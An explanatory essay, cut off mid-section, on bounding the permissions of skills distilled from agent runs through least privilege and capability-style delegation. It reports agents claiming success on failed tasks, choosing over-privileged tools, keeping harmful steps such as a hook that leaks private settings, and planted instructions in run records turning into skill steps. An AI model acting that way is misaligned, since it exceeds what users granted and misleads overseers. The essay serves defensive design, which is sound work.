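# Permission limits for reusable skills distilled from agent runs

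## Skills distilled from agent runs, and the permissions around them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools. A tool is a function that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as a database query or a command shell, and a tool call is one request to run that function with particular arguments. The software runs the function and returns the result, the model chooses its next call, and this repeats until the task ends. A run is one attempt at one task, from the initial request to the outcome. The run record, which many papers call a trace or a trajectory, is the ordered log of the run's tool calls, results and outcome.

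A skill is a written or coded procedure that agents can follow in later tasks. People write many skills by hand. A language model writes a distilled skill by reading the records of one or more agent runs and describing how to repeat what the agent did. The practice is new. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of research on skill libraries that change over time, covers 124 papers up to the end of May 2026, 103 of them from that year.

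Every agent run has permissions, which are rights to use a tool on certain resources or with certain arguments, such as writing files in one folder. After the run ends, other agents use the skill distilled from it, and their permissions are different and often wider. The skill needs some limit on what it may do for those agents, and the obvious place to look for that limit is the run that produced it.

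### The skill format

Many agent products now share one format for skills. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced it in October, and the company released it as an open standard that December. A skill in this format is a folder with a file named SKILL.md. The file opens with metadata that gives at least a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

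An agent loads a skill in three stages, which the Agent Skills standard calls discovery, activation and execution. At startup, the host program (the application that runs the model and executes its tool calls) puts only the name and description of each installed skill into the model's prompt. The body of SKILL.md enters the prompt when a task matches the description, and the skill's other files follow later if the task requires them.

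Anthropic illustrates the sequence with a skill for PDF files. Claude first sees only the skill's short description. When a user's request concerns a PDF, Claude opens SKILL.md with a shell command, finds a reference to a second file about filling in forms, and reads that too before starting work. The folder also contains a Python script that extracts the form fields from a PDF. Claude can run the script without loading its code into the prompt, which saves space but also means that an agent can execute part of a skill without having read it.

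### From run record to skill

The idea of distilling skills from agent runs predates the skill format. Voyager, a 2023 system, kept a library of code skills. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a model extracted routines from web-browsing runs that an automatic judge had marked as successful, and replaced specific details with placeholders, such as "{product-name}" for "dry cat food".

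Two systems from spring 2026 show current practice. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) condenses many runs into one skill that covers a whole domain, such as spreadsheet work. *SkillX* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds a searchable library of small skills. Both systems follow much the same stages.

The agent first works through a set of tasks while software records each run. In Trace2Skill, a record includes the request, a series of steps, and a final mark of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Each step contains the model's reasoning, the tool call and the result. Two hundred records, with more than fifty turns each, took less than two GPU-hours to produce. The steps list every tool the agent called, but not the other tools it could have called.

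The next step is to choose which runs to learn from. SkillX extracts skills only from successful runs, while Trace2Skill also uses failed ones. In Trace2Skill, one model reads each success in a single pass and proposes an edit to the skill. Another investigates each failure by opening files and comparing the agent's answer with the correct one. If it cannot explain the failure, the system drops the record. Ni and colleagues tested these edits on a human-written spreadsheet skill, with which Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B model had scored 48.33% on the benchmark SpreadsheetBench-Verified. Edits drawn from successes alone lowered the score by 21.83 points, edits from failures alone raised it by 17.50, and the two together raised it by 21.50.

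SkillX compresses each successful run into an ordered plan that leaves out exploration, backtracking, and trial and error. For each step, it then writes a "functional" skill with a name, a note on inputs and outputs, and the pattern of tool calls that completed the step. A third kind of entry, the "atomic" skill, describes a single tool's usual parameters and the ways it tends to fail.

A model that distills a skill from records of agent runs has to guess which steps mattered. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *Workflow-to-Skill* that these records contain redundant and accidental steps and may lack rare steps that safety depends on. For instance, the record of a run where nothing went wrong will contain no rollback.

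The next step is to replace the run's specific values with variables. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi et al., 2026) gives the example of two household tasks in a text-based simulation. In one run, the agent opens two drawers, tries a desk and a bed, and takes a book. In the other, it tries two shelves, opens two drawers, and takes a mug. With variables for the location and the object, both runs become the same loop, in which the agent goes to the next location, opens it if it opens, looks for the object, and takes it once found. The variables make the procedure reusable, but they can also make it broader than the run. For example, if the agent wrote to one folder, the resulting procedure writes to whichever folder it is given.

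Both systems merge and check their material before storing it. Trace2Skill combines proposed edits in rounds, favouring those that recur across many records and discarding most one-offs. Its automatic checks reject edits to files that do not exist, hold back edits that collide on the same lines, and test the format of the result. SkillX merges similar skills and rejects any that call a tool or parameter missing from the environment's tool list. This check catches invented tools, but it does not establish that the run behind a skill used the tools the skill calls.

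After distilling skills from the first runs, SkillX also has the agent try tools that those runs never used or often got wrong. It creates new tasks from the results and distils skills from those as well. The library therefore ends up covering tools that the original tasks did not touch. This is legitimate because the new skills come from new runs, but the phrase "learned from these tasks" may reveal little about which tools the library can call.

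The last stage is retrieval. A Trace2Skill skill goes into the agent's prompt without a search. SkillX looks up plans from similar tasks, has the model rewrite them as a rough plan for the new task, and uses each step of that plan as a search query for functional and atomic skills. The model discards retrieved skills that do not apply, and the rest go into the prompt.

The gains can be large, and they carry over from one model to another, so the agent that uses a skill will often not be the agent whose run produced it. Wang and colleagues built their library with GLM-4.6 and gave it to the weaker Qwen3-32B, whose average score on the tool-calling benchmark BFCL-v3 rose from 53.67% to 63.67%. GLM-4.6 itself gained less than three points. In Trace2Skill, a skill that a 35-billion-parameter model wrote from its own runs raised a 122-billion-parameter model's score on a test of questions about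 Wikipedia tables by 57.65 points, from a baseline of 23.73%.

An agent that uses a distilled skill usually won't see the record of the run that produced it. *Work2Skill* (2026), which distils skills from recordings of computer use, tells its skill-writing model that the later agent will receive the skill and its bundled files but not the recording or the action trace. That agent can't learn what the record might have shown about permissions unless someone copied the information into the skill or kept it elsewhere.

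### Products that save skills from their own runs

Skill distillation is now used outside research. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command for it called `/run-skill-generator`. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the command gets a project's application running from a clean environment, records what worked (the install commands, environment variables and launch script) and commits the recipe to the project as a skill. A second command, `/verify`, builds and runs an application to confirm that a code change does what it should. If there is no recorded recipe, it saves what worked in its own SKILL.md file. Later runs and other agents follow the same steps.

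A procedure saved from one successful run may execute many times without anyone asking for it by name. For example, if a project has a skill named `verify` when a session starts, Claude Code's default instructions have Claude run it before each commit, unless the commit changes only documentation or tests.

*Hermes Agent*, from the AI company Nous Research, describes an open-ended assistant of the same name that has a built-in learning loop, creating skills from experience and improving them during use. According to the company's *Skills System*, the agent has standing instructions to save any non-trivial workflow, which in practice covers a multi-step procedure worth repeating, a working path found after errors, or a correction from the user. It can create, change and delete its own skills with a tool named `skill_manage`. A user can also request a skill, for example with `/learn how I just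 deployed the staging server`.

By default, Hermes writes these skills without asking, sometimes in a background review after the conversation has moved on. An optional setting holds each change until a person approves it. Under the house style of "lessons, not logs", skills should leave out dates, incident histories and quoted chat. This is sensible for keeping skills short, but it also removes most of what would let a later reader work out where a procedure came from.

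### Where permissions live

A skill consists of text and code, and its permissions are set outside it. The host program decides whether to execute each tool call, and outside systems, such as a database or a mail server, accept or refuse the credentials that come with the call. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 36 agent systems and 51 academic papers, states that naming a capability in a skill's guidance does not grant permission to use it. For example, a skill may end with "mail the report to the sales team", but an agent that has no way to send mail cannot carry out that instruction.

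A host may, however, treat a skill's metadata as a grant of permission. Claude Code, for example, treats the `allowed-tools` field as advance approval for the listed tools. Xia and colleagues recommend that the host's own policy decide each action, with the skill's declaration as only one input.

The wording of a skill matters a good deal even when the skill grants no permissions. Zhang and colleagues point out that a skill, unlike a tool, need not add any new action; it organises actions the agent already has. An agent that can already send mail may well follow a skill's line about mailing the report. That line gives the agent no new right, but it directs the agent to use one that the original run may have lacked or did not use.

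### The report run

Suppose a company asks an agent for its weekly sales report and grants it five tools: database query, shell, file write, file read and send mail. The database account is read-only. The agent's first query fails because of a misspelled column name, and its second returns the week's orders. The agent then uses the shell to run a short Python script that totals revenue by region, and writes the totals to a file in the reports folder. The sales manager accepts the report. The agent never used the file-read or send-mail tools.

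A model now distils this run into a skill. Six sets of permissions are involved. The table covers the case where the skill is faithful, meaning its procedure repeats the successful steps and adds nothing, and a later caller administers the sales database.

| Set | Definition | In the report run |
|---|---|---|
| G, granted | The permissions the original run held, whether or not it used them | Query, shell, file write, file read, send mail |
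| U, used | The permissions the run exercised in the steps that led to its success | Query, shell, file write |
| N, needed | The smallest set with which the procedure can do its task | Query on the orders table, shell for the one script, file write in the reports folder |
| D, declared | The permissions listed in the skill's own metadata | Query, shell, file write |
| A, called | The permissions the procedure's instructions and code would exercise if an agent followed them | Query, shell, file write |
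| C, caller's | The permissions of the agent or user who later invokes the skill | All five, plus database update |

U always lies within G, because a run cannot use a permission it does not hold. N depends on the procedure as written, so a different procedure that had the database add up the totals would need no shell. D and A can each extend beyond U or G, because a model writes the metadata and the instructions, and writing them does not enforce either limit.

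If the host adds no controls, an agent following the skill's procedure can use every permission that the procedure calls for and the caller holds, which is A ∩ C. D has no effect on this unless the host reads it. For the faithful skill, A ∩ C contains query, shell and file write, the same three tools that the run used.

Suppose the distilling model adds a final step that mails the report to the sales team. A now includes send mail, the caller has that permission, and the mail goes out. The original run could have sent it but did not. Suppose instead that the added step marks the reported orders as closed. The original agent could not have done this because its database account was read-only, but the administrator's agent can, and the update succeeds. Limiting the skill to G would block only the second step, while limiting it to U would block both.

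## Why a skill should not exceed the run it came from

A skill needs a limit beyond the permissions of whoever invokes it. When the administrator's agent follows the added step and closes the reported orders, every access check passes. The administrator chose to use the skill but may not know that the step exists, and nobody has seen it work.

The argument for a tighter limit has four premises:

1. A successful run is evidence only about what the agent did in that run.
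2. Whoever approved the run approved one task, while a skill repeats the procedure for other people, on other data and at other times.
3. The model that distils the run can add plausible steps that never happened.
4. The run record contains text from outsiders, and some of it can end up as instructions.

If these hold, neither evidence nor approval supports a permission that the skill has but the run lacked. The skill should not include that permission until someone grants it separately.

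### Least privilege

The limit applies the principle of least privilege, an old rule of computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error. If the report skill has no access to mail, a badly worded instruction cannot make it email the sales figures to a customer.

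Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend "fail-safe defaults", which means starting with no access and adding permissions for stated reasons. People then find mistakes sooner. If the report skill lacks a permission it needs, it will stop and someone will notice the missing report, whereas if it has a permission it doesn't need, it will keep producing good reports and nobody will have a reason to check its permissions.

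Strict least privilege would grant a skill only N, the set of permissions it needs, but nobody knows N in advance. A successful run shows one set of permissions that was enough, so that set is a sensible upper bound. Saltzer and Schroeder treat their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and a design that breaks one needs careful review. A skill whose procedure calls for more permissions than its run had is a good candidate for that review.

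### What a success shows

The sales manager accepted the report, which is good evidence that this query, script and file write, in this order, produced an acceptable report from that week's orders. The agent did not mail the report, so the manager's acceptance provides no evidence about mailing it.

An agent that can write the script can probably manage an email too, but *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes this kind of competence from authority. Evidence of competence shows that an agent is likely to use a permission effectively, but it does not show that the agent will resist instructions hidden in its input or that a later version will deserve the same trust. Test results and task histories also often come from the same session that stands to gain from wider permissions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey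 of agents that change their own memory, skills or workflows through use, likewise concludes that an update that worked once has proved useful but is not thereby authorized for wider use.

The success mark can be wrong, because an agent can report success for a task that failed. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service from Zep AI that distils skills from agent runs. To guard against this error, the service builds a new skill only after a registered tool, an authorised person or an outside system has confirmed the success.

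Even a real success may include an unsafe step. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 pairings of an agent with a method for learning skills from its runs, using a mixture of ordinary and harmful tasks. After learning, agents completed more of the ordinary tasks in 15 pairings and more of the harmful ones in 17. All 21 pairings saved unsafe skills, and 15 then caused harm in a fresh session with only harmless tasks. When Mao and colleagues replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones during learning, the average rate of harm in the fresh session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

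Mao and colleagues built the harmful tasks for the test, so these figures do not measure how often ordinary work produces unsafe skills. They do show that a skill can improve results while preserving a harmful step. A permission limit would only stop the skill from exceeding the run's permissions, so it would not remove a harmful step that those permissions already allowed.

### When the run itself had too much access

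One objection is that if the original agent had far more access than it needed, a limit taken from its run will be far too permissive.

The objection's premise is often true. People grant more permissions than programs need. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined five serverless applications (programs that a cloud provider runs on demand) and cut their permissions by 83% to 99.8%. In one of them, 517 of 570 grants came from deployment tools that did not belong in the running program. Agents also use more privilege than they need. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites ToolPrivBench, a benchmark in which models often chose a higher-privilege tool when a lower-privilege one would do, especially after a temporary failure. In *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of how models choose skills and tools, models failed up to 92.0% of the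 time when a narrow sequence of actions would have been enough but a broader tool looked faster or simpler.

Excess also builds up when an agent keeps permissions it no longer needs. *CreepScope* (2026) compares the permissions an agent holds at each step with the smallest set that step requires and the set the rest of the task requires. In the report run, the agent needs database access only at the start, to query the orders. That access is surplus once the query returns, but it stays in U because U covers the whole run.

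The original run sets only an upper bound on a skill's permissions. A skill that exceeds it needs a separate justification, but one that stays within it may still have too much access. For example, a report skill might have shell access because the original agent used a shell to add up totals, even though the database could have done it. Someone still has to check the skill for permissions it doesn't need.

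### What the approver agreed to

The company allowed one agent to use five tools for one report. Once the procedure becomes a skill, a different agent may follow it for a different department a year later. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, warns that an agent can replay a skill learned from one success in a situation the skill no longer fits.

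In an example from Mao and colleagues, a user asks a coding agent to add a Git hook (a script that runs automatically at certain points in a project's version control) that sends local settings files to a team server, and to save the hook as the standard convention. Many tasks later, in a new session, a second person asks only for the standard hooks in a fresh copy of a project. The agent follows the saved skill and writes a hook that posts the private settings file to the outside server, although this person never agreed to send anything. Without the skill, the same request is safe.

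Chen and colleagues warn that turning experience into a callable procedure can carry stale assumptions and copied permissions into every later use. The report skill could have both problems. If only the sales team could read the reports folder at the time of the run, and the company later opens it to contractors, the same file write would disclose the figures to outsiders. If the distilling model copies the shell permission into the skill's metadata, and the host treats the metadata as approval, a decision that someone made once, for one script, would apply to every later caller.

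Saltzer and Schroeder recommended checking every access to every object. They were sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. A permission copied from an old run may be out of date for the same reason.

The task may change even if nothing else does. *SkillScope* (2026) uses the term "task-conditioned over-privilege" for actions that are legitimate parts of a skill but exceed what the current request requires. For example, running the totals script is reasonable when the sales manager wants a new report, but the manager may only want to know whether last week's report exists, which doesn't require the script.

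This premise is weaker when someone has explicitly approved reuse. A Hermes user who types `/learn how I just deployed the staging server` clearly wants the procedure repeated. That approval covers the deployment the user carried out. It hardly covers a permission the deployment never involved, and it may not cover other people's servers. It can also go out of date. Badhe and Tiwari (2026) note in *Agent Skill Security* that agents may pick up later versions of a skill without human review, so the skill may no longer do what people trusted the first version to do.

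Chen and colleagues use the term "promotion" for moving something from a single episode into a more lasting or general role, and they set conditions for doing so safely. Someone must have authorised the new role. The assumptions that made the original safe must still hold where the skill will run. The selection process must not have discarded evidence against the skill, and the skill must remain traceable to its source.

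### Steps that never happened

A language model that writes up a run tends to produce a procedure that looks complete, even if that means adding steps the agent didn't take. It might add "mail the report to the sales team" because people usually mail weekly reports to somebody. A reviewer could easily miss the addition because it looks like something the agent would have done.

The available evidence suggests that holding a skill to what the agent did makes it more useful. In *Evidence Over Plans*, Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a strong model attempt 86 tasks, keeping a memo of its plans between attempts, and distilled its successes into skills for weaker models. They then compared each skill's wording with the plans and with the commands from the successful attempt. Skills that resembled the commands but not the plans raised the weaker models' scores by an average of 0.377 on a scale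 from 0 to 1, compared with 0.028 for skills that resembled the plans but not the commands.

The comparison is a correlation based on word frequencies, and it concerns usefulness, not permissions. Resembling the commands was not the main factor, since skills that resembled neither the commands nor the plans still gained 0.321. Poor results were instead associated with copying the plans, which is enough to answer the worry that a distiller must be free to write down what the agent only meant to do.

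Zep's service shows that a distiller can, in practice, be limited to claims the record supports. One model proposes a skill and cites recorded events for each claim. Ordinary code confirms that the cited events exist, and a second model judges whether they support the claim. Failed attempts can support a warning but not a step in the procedure. When a skill is supported by only one attempt and its retries, its stated scope must stay within the tools and environments in the evidence. This scope rule is close to a permission limit, though tools and environments are broader categories than rights to particular folders or tables.

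Some steps that the run never took are worth adding to a skill. *Workflow-to-Skill* warns that run records may lack rare steps that safety depends on, and a careful author may want to add a backup or a rollback. The permission limit allows this because it restricts permissions, not steps. For example, the report skill could first write the totals to a temporary file, since the run could already write files in that folder. If a rollback requires the right to restore a database, somebody should decide whether to grant that right.

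### Outsiders' text and the confused deputy

A run record contains whatever the tools returned, which may include web pages, emails or customers' comments in a table of orders. One threat Chalef and colleagues list for their service is that a distilling model may mistake instructions in such text for part of the procedure and keep them in the skill. Outsiders can also plant such instructions, so a poisoned run record can produce a harmful skill even when everyone who handles it acts in good faith.

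During the original run, an outsider's text could influence only actions the original agent was able to take, but once the text is in a skill, it can influence any action a later caller's agent is able to take. This is a version of the problem that *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes in a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The compiler overwrote the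 billing records, and the company lost them.

Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct until the staff added the licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. Hardy's solution is a capability, an object that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

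*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) formally defines the confused deputy problem. It occurs when a user who lacks a privilege sends a request to a deputy that has it, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. The order-closing step fits this definition if we count the skill's instruction as the request. The original agent could not update the database, but the administrator's agent can, and it does so because of a line that came from the original agent's run.

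Choosing a skill is weak evidence that the administrator wanted everything in it. If the administrator had read the line and wanted the orders closed, choosing the skill would count as requesting that. But an agent often loads a skill because a short description matches the task, and it can run a bundled script without reading it.

The mail step does not fit Gallo's definition, because the original agent had permission to send mail. The confused-deputy argument therefore supports a limit at G, while the arguments from evidence and approval support the tighter limit at U.

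### Callers with fewer permissions

A later caller can also have less access than the original agent. For example, an analyst whose agent has no shell access may invoke the report skill, which came from a run that used a shell. If the skill brought the shell permission with it, the analyst would gain access that nobody had granted, much as Tymshare's user gained access to the billing file through the compiler's permissions.

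The permission limit does not prevent this, because the shell is within the limit. A second rule has to. A skill's declared set, D, can restrict what a caller's agent does but cannot add to what the caller has, so the most that the skill may use in any one invocation is D ∩ C, the permissions that appear both in its declaration and in the caller's set. For the report skill, D contains query, shell and file write:

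| Caller | C | D ∩ C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator's agent | All five tools, plus database update | Query, shell, file write | The report runs, but a step that closes orders fails |
| Analyst's agent | Query, file read, file write | Query, file write | The query runs, but the totals script does not |
| Mail assistant | File read, send mail | None | The skill cannot start |

The analyst may find this annoying, since the skill works for other people. The analyst can ask for shell access or use a version of the skill that totals the figures in the database. Borrowing the original agent's credentials would recreate the problem with the compiler.

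Designs for agent systems already use this rule. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the permissions at the end of a chain of agents cannot exceed the intersection of the sets held along it, so an agent can do no more than its caller. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents that modify themselves, intersects the configured permissions with those the calling process holds at the time of each operation. Checking at each operation matters because a caller's permissions may change after the skill is installed.

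The intersection must also account for resources. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the example that permission to read one customer's case is narrower than permission to read all support records, although both are read permissions. Likewise, if the report skill may write only in the reports folder and the analyst may write only in a personal folder, both have permission to write files, but they share no folder where the skill can write.

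### Delegation that can only shrink

Systems built on capabilities follow a general rule for passing authority on: a holder can hand over what it has, or less, but never more. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) applies the rule to skills that hand work to other skills. If a research skill calls a file-writing skill, it can pass on at most its own permissions, and the same holds at every further step. If $C_i$ is the set of permissions at step $i$, then

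$$C_{i+1} \subseteq C_i.$$

So no later step can have a permission that was absent at the start. Gallo adds that a permission dropped at one step cannot return later.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the rule to purposes, data and destinations as well as tools. In its example, an agent is allowed to summarise confidential contracts and send the results to the user or to internal systems. The agent can create a helper that may only format the summary and send it to the user. If the agent tries to let the helper also send it to an external web address, the system refuses before the helper receives any work.

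A distilled skill only influences how a later agent uses its own permissions, and the original agent's permissions may have expired by then, so the skill is not quite a delegation. The shrinking rule therefore applies by analogy, though the analogy is close. Gallo's version even allows for a next step that does not yet exist when the previous one finishes, which is the usual situation for a skill stored in a library. The analogy is less useful for a skill merged from several runs, which may combine permissions that no single run held together.

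### When a new task needs more

The most practical objection is that work changes, so a skill that can never exceed its first run would soon be useless. The company may decide it wants the report mailed after all, or may move half its orders to a second database.

Zhang and Zhang observe that a task's requirements can rise, fall or change in kind even when the agent has not changed. A coding agent that moves from testing its work to publishing it needs a more consequential permission, even with the same model and tools. A narrow grant that nobody can change will eventually stop useful work or produce so many confirmation requests that people approve them without thinking.

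They propose a ceiling, B, that the user fixes in advance. The permissions active at time $t$ are whatever the system proposes, cut down to fit under the ceiling:

$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B.$$

Good results can justify using more of the permissions under the ceiling, but only a new grant from the user can raise it. Zhang and Zhang prove that, under this rule, no change in the agent can produce effects beyond what users have granted, provided that an outside monitor checks every protected action, accounts for all of each action's possible effects, and is beyond the agent's control. Accounting for all possible effects is difficult when the action is a shell command.

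*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* proposes the same remedy for an agent that needs more permissions than its parent could give. The system should obtain a new grant from an independent authority rather than treat the grant as delegated by the parent.

The report skill need not require a confirmation every week. The company could grant an agent permission to send mail to the sales team's address, let it produce and mail one report, and check that the right people received it. A model could then distil that run into a new skill. The new skill's limit would include sending mail, just as the old one's included writing files, because someone had allowed it and an agent had done it successfully.

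## Working out the limit from the run record

A permission limit depends on what the original agent could do and what it actually did. The run record lists the calls the agent made but usually not the tools it left alone, so some of the information has to come from elsewhere. For a single run, the procedure is:

1. Confirm that the run succeeded.
2. Collect the permissions the agent held, which form the granted set, G.
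3. List the agent's tool calls, with their arguments and results.
4. Drop the calls that did not contribute to the success.
5. Map each remaining call to a tool, a resource and a range of arguments. The result is the used set, U.
6. Decide which arguments may vary in later use, and how far.
7. Set the limit at G or U, and check that the skill fits within it.

Ordinary code can work out most of the limit from the run record. Deciding which calls mattered and how far an argument may vary takes judgement, so a person should review those decisions.

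### Which runs count

A limit taken from a failed run has no evidence behind it. In Zep's service, Chalef and colleagues set detailed rules for what counts as a confirmed success. They store a run's reported outcome separately from the evidence for it, which is classed as none, self-reported or independent. The service sets this level based on who submits the confirmation and ignores any level the submitter states. An agent can submit only a self-report, so it cannot provide independent evidence for its own run. If two confirmations conflict, the service will not automatically admit a skill from that run.

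These rules authenticate who confirmed an outcome, but they do not prove that the outcome is true, as Chalef and colleagues acknowledge. In the report run, the sales manager's acceptance would count as independent if the manager had permission to verify outcomes, but the manager could still have missed an error in the totals.

The service treats a run and its retries as one "attempt family". If an agent fails twice and then succeeds, the service counts one success, however many records the agent leaves.

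The service's rule that claims must cite recorded events also applies to the summaries of each run. A model writes each summary, and code deletes any claim in it that it cannot match to an event. The distilling model uses the summaries to choose relevant runs, but must take its evidence from the events. Code may correct a citation when the right event is certain, but a claim that no event supports still fails. A line about mailing the report should fail, because the record has no mail event to cite.

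When a skill has only one attempt family behind it, the procedure may not keep identifiers from the run. The scope rule for such skills limits them to the tools and environments in their evidence, but it only affects which searches return a skill and does not grant or block anything. It would stop the report skill from being presented as a mail skill, but not from writing files outside the reports folder.

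Skills made under these rules still raised the pass rates of three weaker models by 4.5 to 18.8 points. The gains were mostly on tasks that the stronger model behind the skills had solved.

### From calls to permissions

The host's configuration shows which tools it offered the agent, and the agent's credentials show what outside systems would have accepted. Both can change after the run, so the host should save a copy of each at the time of the run, along with any permission a person approved partway through. For the report run, G contains five tools and their bounds. Suppose file write covered the sales team's whole workspace, which holds the reports folder, a price list and the staff's commission records.

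The agent made four calls: a query that failed, a query that worked, a shell command and a file write. The failed query used the same permission as the successful one, so dropping it from the list doesn't change U. If the agent had also looked through the commission records for regional totals and found nothing useful, keeping that call in the list would add permission to read those records to U, and the skill might get it too.

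A call that returns an error can still be useful. For example, a command can create a folder before it fails, and a later step may write to that folder. A better test than the error message is whether any later successful step depended on the call's result or effect. If that is unclear, the fail-safe choice is to drop the call. Calls that the host refused never belong in U, because the agent did not exercise the permission.

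The next step is to turn calls into permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which least privilege can apply, including the tools an agent can see, the arguments of each call and the amount of data a call returns. The level greatly affects how much a permission allows. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues contrast permission to use a transfer function with permission to transfer $100 to Bob in *PAuth*. Likewise, a mapping that recorded only the tool would list permission to write files for the report run, although the agent wrote only one file in one folder.

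Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, automate the mapping for online services such as Gmail and Slack. These services group their functions into OAuth scopes, which are named bundles that a user can grant to an application. MiniScope takes the list of functions in each scope from the service's public documentation and looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call:

$$\min \sum_{v} \text{cost}(v)\,x_v \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{v \in S_i} x_v \ge 1 \ \text{ for every call } i.$$

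Here $x_v$ is 1 if the set includes scope $v$ and 0 if it does not, $S_i$ contains the scopes that allow call $i$, and each scope is weighted by the number of functions it allows. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the smallest set overall, because a function can belong to several scopes. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 functions do.

Language models did this job less well. Zhu and colleagues gave them the same documentation and the planned calls, and asked for the smallest sufficient set of permissions. GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found it in 70–83% of cases, and two open models found it in 20–34%. When the stronger models erred, they usually granted too much. Errors became more common as tasks involved more calls and more services. Names may also have misled the models, since Outlook's `Mail.Read` looks like a narrower version of `Mail.ReadWrite`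 but is not one. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but there is little reason to use any model for a lookup that code can do exactly.

There may be more than one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope uses its cost model to choose among the candidates and does not discuss whether the best answer is unique. Suppose the week's orders are in both a database table and an exported file. Permission to read either would be enough, and neither permission includes the other. A count of functions will not show which is more sensitive, so whoever approves the limit should see both options.

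Shell commands are harder to map, because the text of a command may not reveal which files it touches. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) addresses this by auditing each action twice. The software examines the command, its flags and its paths before execution, and changed files, process logs and service records afterwards. Each audit scores the action on six kinds of risk, such as changing data, contacting outside systems and reading secrets, and the software keeps the higher score for each kind.

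A run record with both views of the totals script would support a narrow entry in U for running that script on the query results without changing any other files. The command's text alone would not be enough to support that entry.

### How far an argument may vary

Suppose the agent wrote its totals to `reports/sales-2026-11-30.csv`. Taken literally, U contains only the right to write that one file, which is no use the following week. The distilling model therefore replaces part of the path with a variable, and its choice determines how much the skill can write:

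| Path in the skill | What the skill could write |
|---|---|
| `reports/sales-2026-11-30.csv` | The original report, again |
| `reports/sales-{date}.csv` | A new report each week, or a replacement for an old one |
| `reports/{file}` | Any file in the folder, including other teams' reports |
| `{path}` | Any file in the workspace, including the price list and commission records |

All four versions use the same file-write tool, so a limit that named only tools would allow any of them. The company asked for a weekly report, so the date has to change. Nothing in the request or the run called for a different folder or file type. The limit should therefore be `reports/sales-{date}.csv`. If the host can restrict the skill to creating new files, the skill also can't overwrite old reports.

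The same approach works for the other calls. An argument should stay fixed unless the task requires it to change, in which case it should be limited to the narrowest pattern that covers the expected values and lies within G. The query is still limited to the orders table but can use a new date range, and the shell permission still covers only the one script. The record of a single run cannot show which arguments should vary, because it contains only one value for each. The original request or records of further runs may show which ones should.

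Who supplies the value also matters. The skill can work out the date from the calendar, but if it took the file name from a customer's comment in the orders table, an outsider would choose where the skill writes.

Replacing an address with a placeholder widens a skill's reach in the same way. If the agent had mailed the report to `sales-team@example.com` and the distilling model wrote `{recipient}` instead, a procedure for sending sales figures to colleagues would become one for sending them to anybody. Zhu and colleagues give a similar example from Slack, where the standard permission to send a message normally covers every user in the workspace. They suggest that software could read the recipient from the agent's plan and allow only that person or channel. They left this out of MiniScope's basic design because users who have to approve every recipient may start approving everything. This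 is less of a concern for a skill, because someone can set the allowed recipients once, when the skill is made.

*Permissions on the Loose* describes a cloud computing tool that does this kind of widening. It works out a program's permissions and merges the names of individual resources into patterns that cover every name with the same beginning. When the tool considers adding permissions that its analysis may have missed, it does not give write access to a function that has only read data. This rule is sensible for skills too. However, the check lets through any permission that the tool has not classified as read or write. A skill's limit should exclude such a permission until someone has classified it.

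Zep's ban on identifiers helps keep one customer's names and private addresses from reaching another, but it makes narrow limits harder to write, because such a limit may depend on a particular folder or address. One of Zep's published skills, distilled from a simulated household, tells the agent to cool "the requested item" and put it in "the requested receptacle". That wording is harmless in a simulated kitchen, but a skill that put the requested figures in the requested folder would need a limit stored outside its instructions, where the folder's real name could remain.

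Some evidence suggests that argument ranges are worth the effort. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a method that checks an agent's calls against a plan for the task. In a test on 76 tasks, attacks succeeded 10.2% of the time when the method checked only the choice of tool, and 5.5% when it also checked arguments. Checking arguments raised the share of harmless calls flagged from 10.1% to 17.3%, but both versions blocked 16.2% of harmless tasks.

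### Choosing between G and U

The skill's declared set, D, should contain everything the procedure needs and nothing beyond the limit:

$$N \subseteq D \subseteq L,$$

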